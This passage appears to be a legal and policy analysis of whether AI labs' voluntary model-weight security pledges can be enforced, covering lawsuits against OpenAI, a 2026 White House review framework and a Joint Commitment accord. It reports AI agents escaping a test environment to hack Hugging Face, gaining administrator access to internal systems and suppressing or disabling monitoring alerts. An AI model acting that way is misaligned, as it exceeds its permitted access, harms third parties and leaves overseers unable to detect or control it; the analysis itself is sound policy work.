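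The FTC would also have to show that the statement was likely to affect customers' decisions. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday may not care who can copy the model. A bank might care a little more, but mainly about its own data. Investors have a clearer interest because the weights are among a developer's most valuable assets. Securities law also punishes misleading statements, which could matter more as AI companies go public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus was already circulating in September 2026.

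Federal action seems unlikely for now. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball noted, not the FTC. Trump's remark was offhand and about bad actors, so it's only weak evidence of how the FTC would treat a company's false claim about its own security.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

States have been more active. The California Attorney General's Office filed its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The complaint is the closest thing so far to a court test of voluntary safety promises. It followed a July attack in which OpenAI's experimental AI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI said it learned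 of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted the company.

California sued OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same challenge and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

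The opening allegations don't mention either pledge. Citing them is unnecessary because OpenAI's own statements about monitoring and test environments are more specific than anything it signed in 2023 or 2024. The case is also about AI agents escaping and attacking others, whereas Commitment 3 is about intruders and staff who take the weights.

One allegation comes closer to weight security. According to the complaint, groups of agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Administrators can often read files that ordinary staff can't, so a court examining that attack might have to look at controls that also protect weights. Boone adds that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If so, a thief might be able to use an agent to do the same.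 The opening allegations don't include a claim that the agents took any weights.

Two other cases don't rely on the pledges either. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI under the state's trade-practices law, alleging that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. A class action over the Hugging Face attack relies on a Californian law against unauthorised access to computers, so OpenAI's liability wouldn't depend on anything it had promised. No regulator or court appears to have relied so far on either pledge's promise about model weights.

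### Government contracts and reputation

A government can turn a voluntary promise into a binding one by writing it into a contract. If an agency bought a model on the condition that its developer limit access to the weights, the agency could cancel the contract after a breach. A contractor that lied about its security could also face a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the federal government recover three times its losses. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that governments use contracts this way.

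Making the pledges a condition of government contracts would reach only companies that want to sell to the government. Because a buyer mostly cares about the product it is buying, a contract might not cover a stronger model still in testing, the kind Commitment 3 most clearly protects. Neither pledge mentions contracts, so each agency would have to add the condition itself.

Concern for its reputation can give a company a reason to keep a pledge even without a contract, but only if people find out when it fails. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public learned of those warnings through journalists. Poor security for model weights may go unnoticed until somebody steals them.

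### The review framework of summer 2026

The Trump administration has made its own voluntary arrangements with AI companies. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to frontier models before wider release. An earlier draft of the order had a much longer review period, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). In July officials were negotiating standards on benchmarks, timelines and who should get access to new models in the United States and abroad.

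Companies agreed to the resulting framework at a White House meeting in August. The administration kept it private, so outsiders know about it only from leaks and sources. Fortune reports that a developer can submit a model for review for up to 30 days before release, and that the model should be nearly ready for launch. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", and the tests used to decide may be classified.

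The framework's one reported security provision keeps the model in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed access logs and limited access for the company's own employees. This is stricter in some ways than Commitment 3, which doesn't mention logs and allows access to anyone whose job requires it.

But the protection lasts at most a month. If a company kept a model in-house for six months before launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, an engineer could steal it in the first five, before these rules applied. It's also unclear whether the company or the government runs the secure environment. If the government received its own copy of the weights, there would be one more place to steal them from.

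Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Even if it works that way in practice, an unpublished voluntary framework is hard to call a regulation that has come into force, so it doesn't end the White House commitments. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would be more likely to count as one if Congress passed it, because it would create a federal framework under civilian control. Even then, whether Commitment 3 ended would depend on what the act required for weights.

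### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its terms take up a single page. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four "layers" that each company agreed to:

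- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These controls should also ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check.
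- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Webindia123's account quotes much of the document but includes nothing on model weights, insiders or outside attackers. Neither that account nor the summary by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions the 2023 commitments. The word "cybersecurity" does appear, but it refers to a danger that models might pose to others. Mascellino connects the line about hacking to the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. The agreement would overlap with Commitment 3 if a model broke into the company's own storage and copied its weights out, but not if an engineer did.

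The audits probably don't have to cover weight security, because the auditor checks whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection" in the agreement are working. If Elm signed, its auditor could stop after confirming that the company's monitoring would catch a model attacking an outside website. The auditor wouldn't have to find out that an engineer can avoid the approval rule by splitting the weights into 41 files.

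A company could choose a wider audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the practice as outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists access controls, logging and monitoring, which are the controls that matter for Commitment 3, among the subjects that a company's own auditors could examine. But the choice belongs to the company, and Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the agreement lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

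The Joint Commitment doesn't replace the 2023 commitments. Its signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, so they evidently didn't think they had signed a regulation. Eleven of the sixteen White House signatories, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, are not among the six companies. (The sixth, xAI, had signed only in Seoul.)

The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI is no easier to enforce directly. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Signatories and officials disagree about how much it settles. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called it a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) regards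 it as a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions unanswered.

It is easier to check than Commitment 3 in one respect, because whether a company has hired an outside auditor or set up a board committee is a plain fact. A false claim about either would make a much simpler deception case than a dispute over the word "robust". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to add weight security to the audits.
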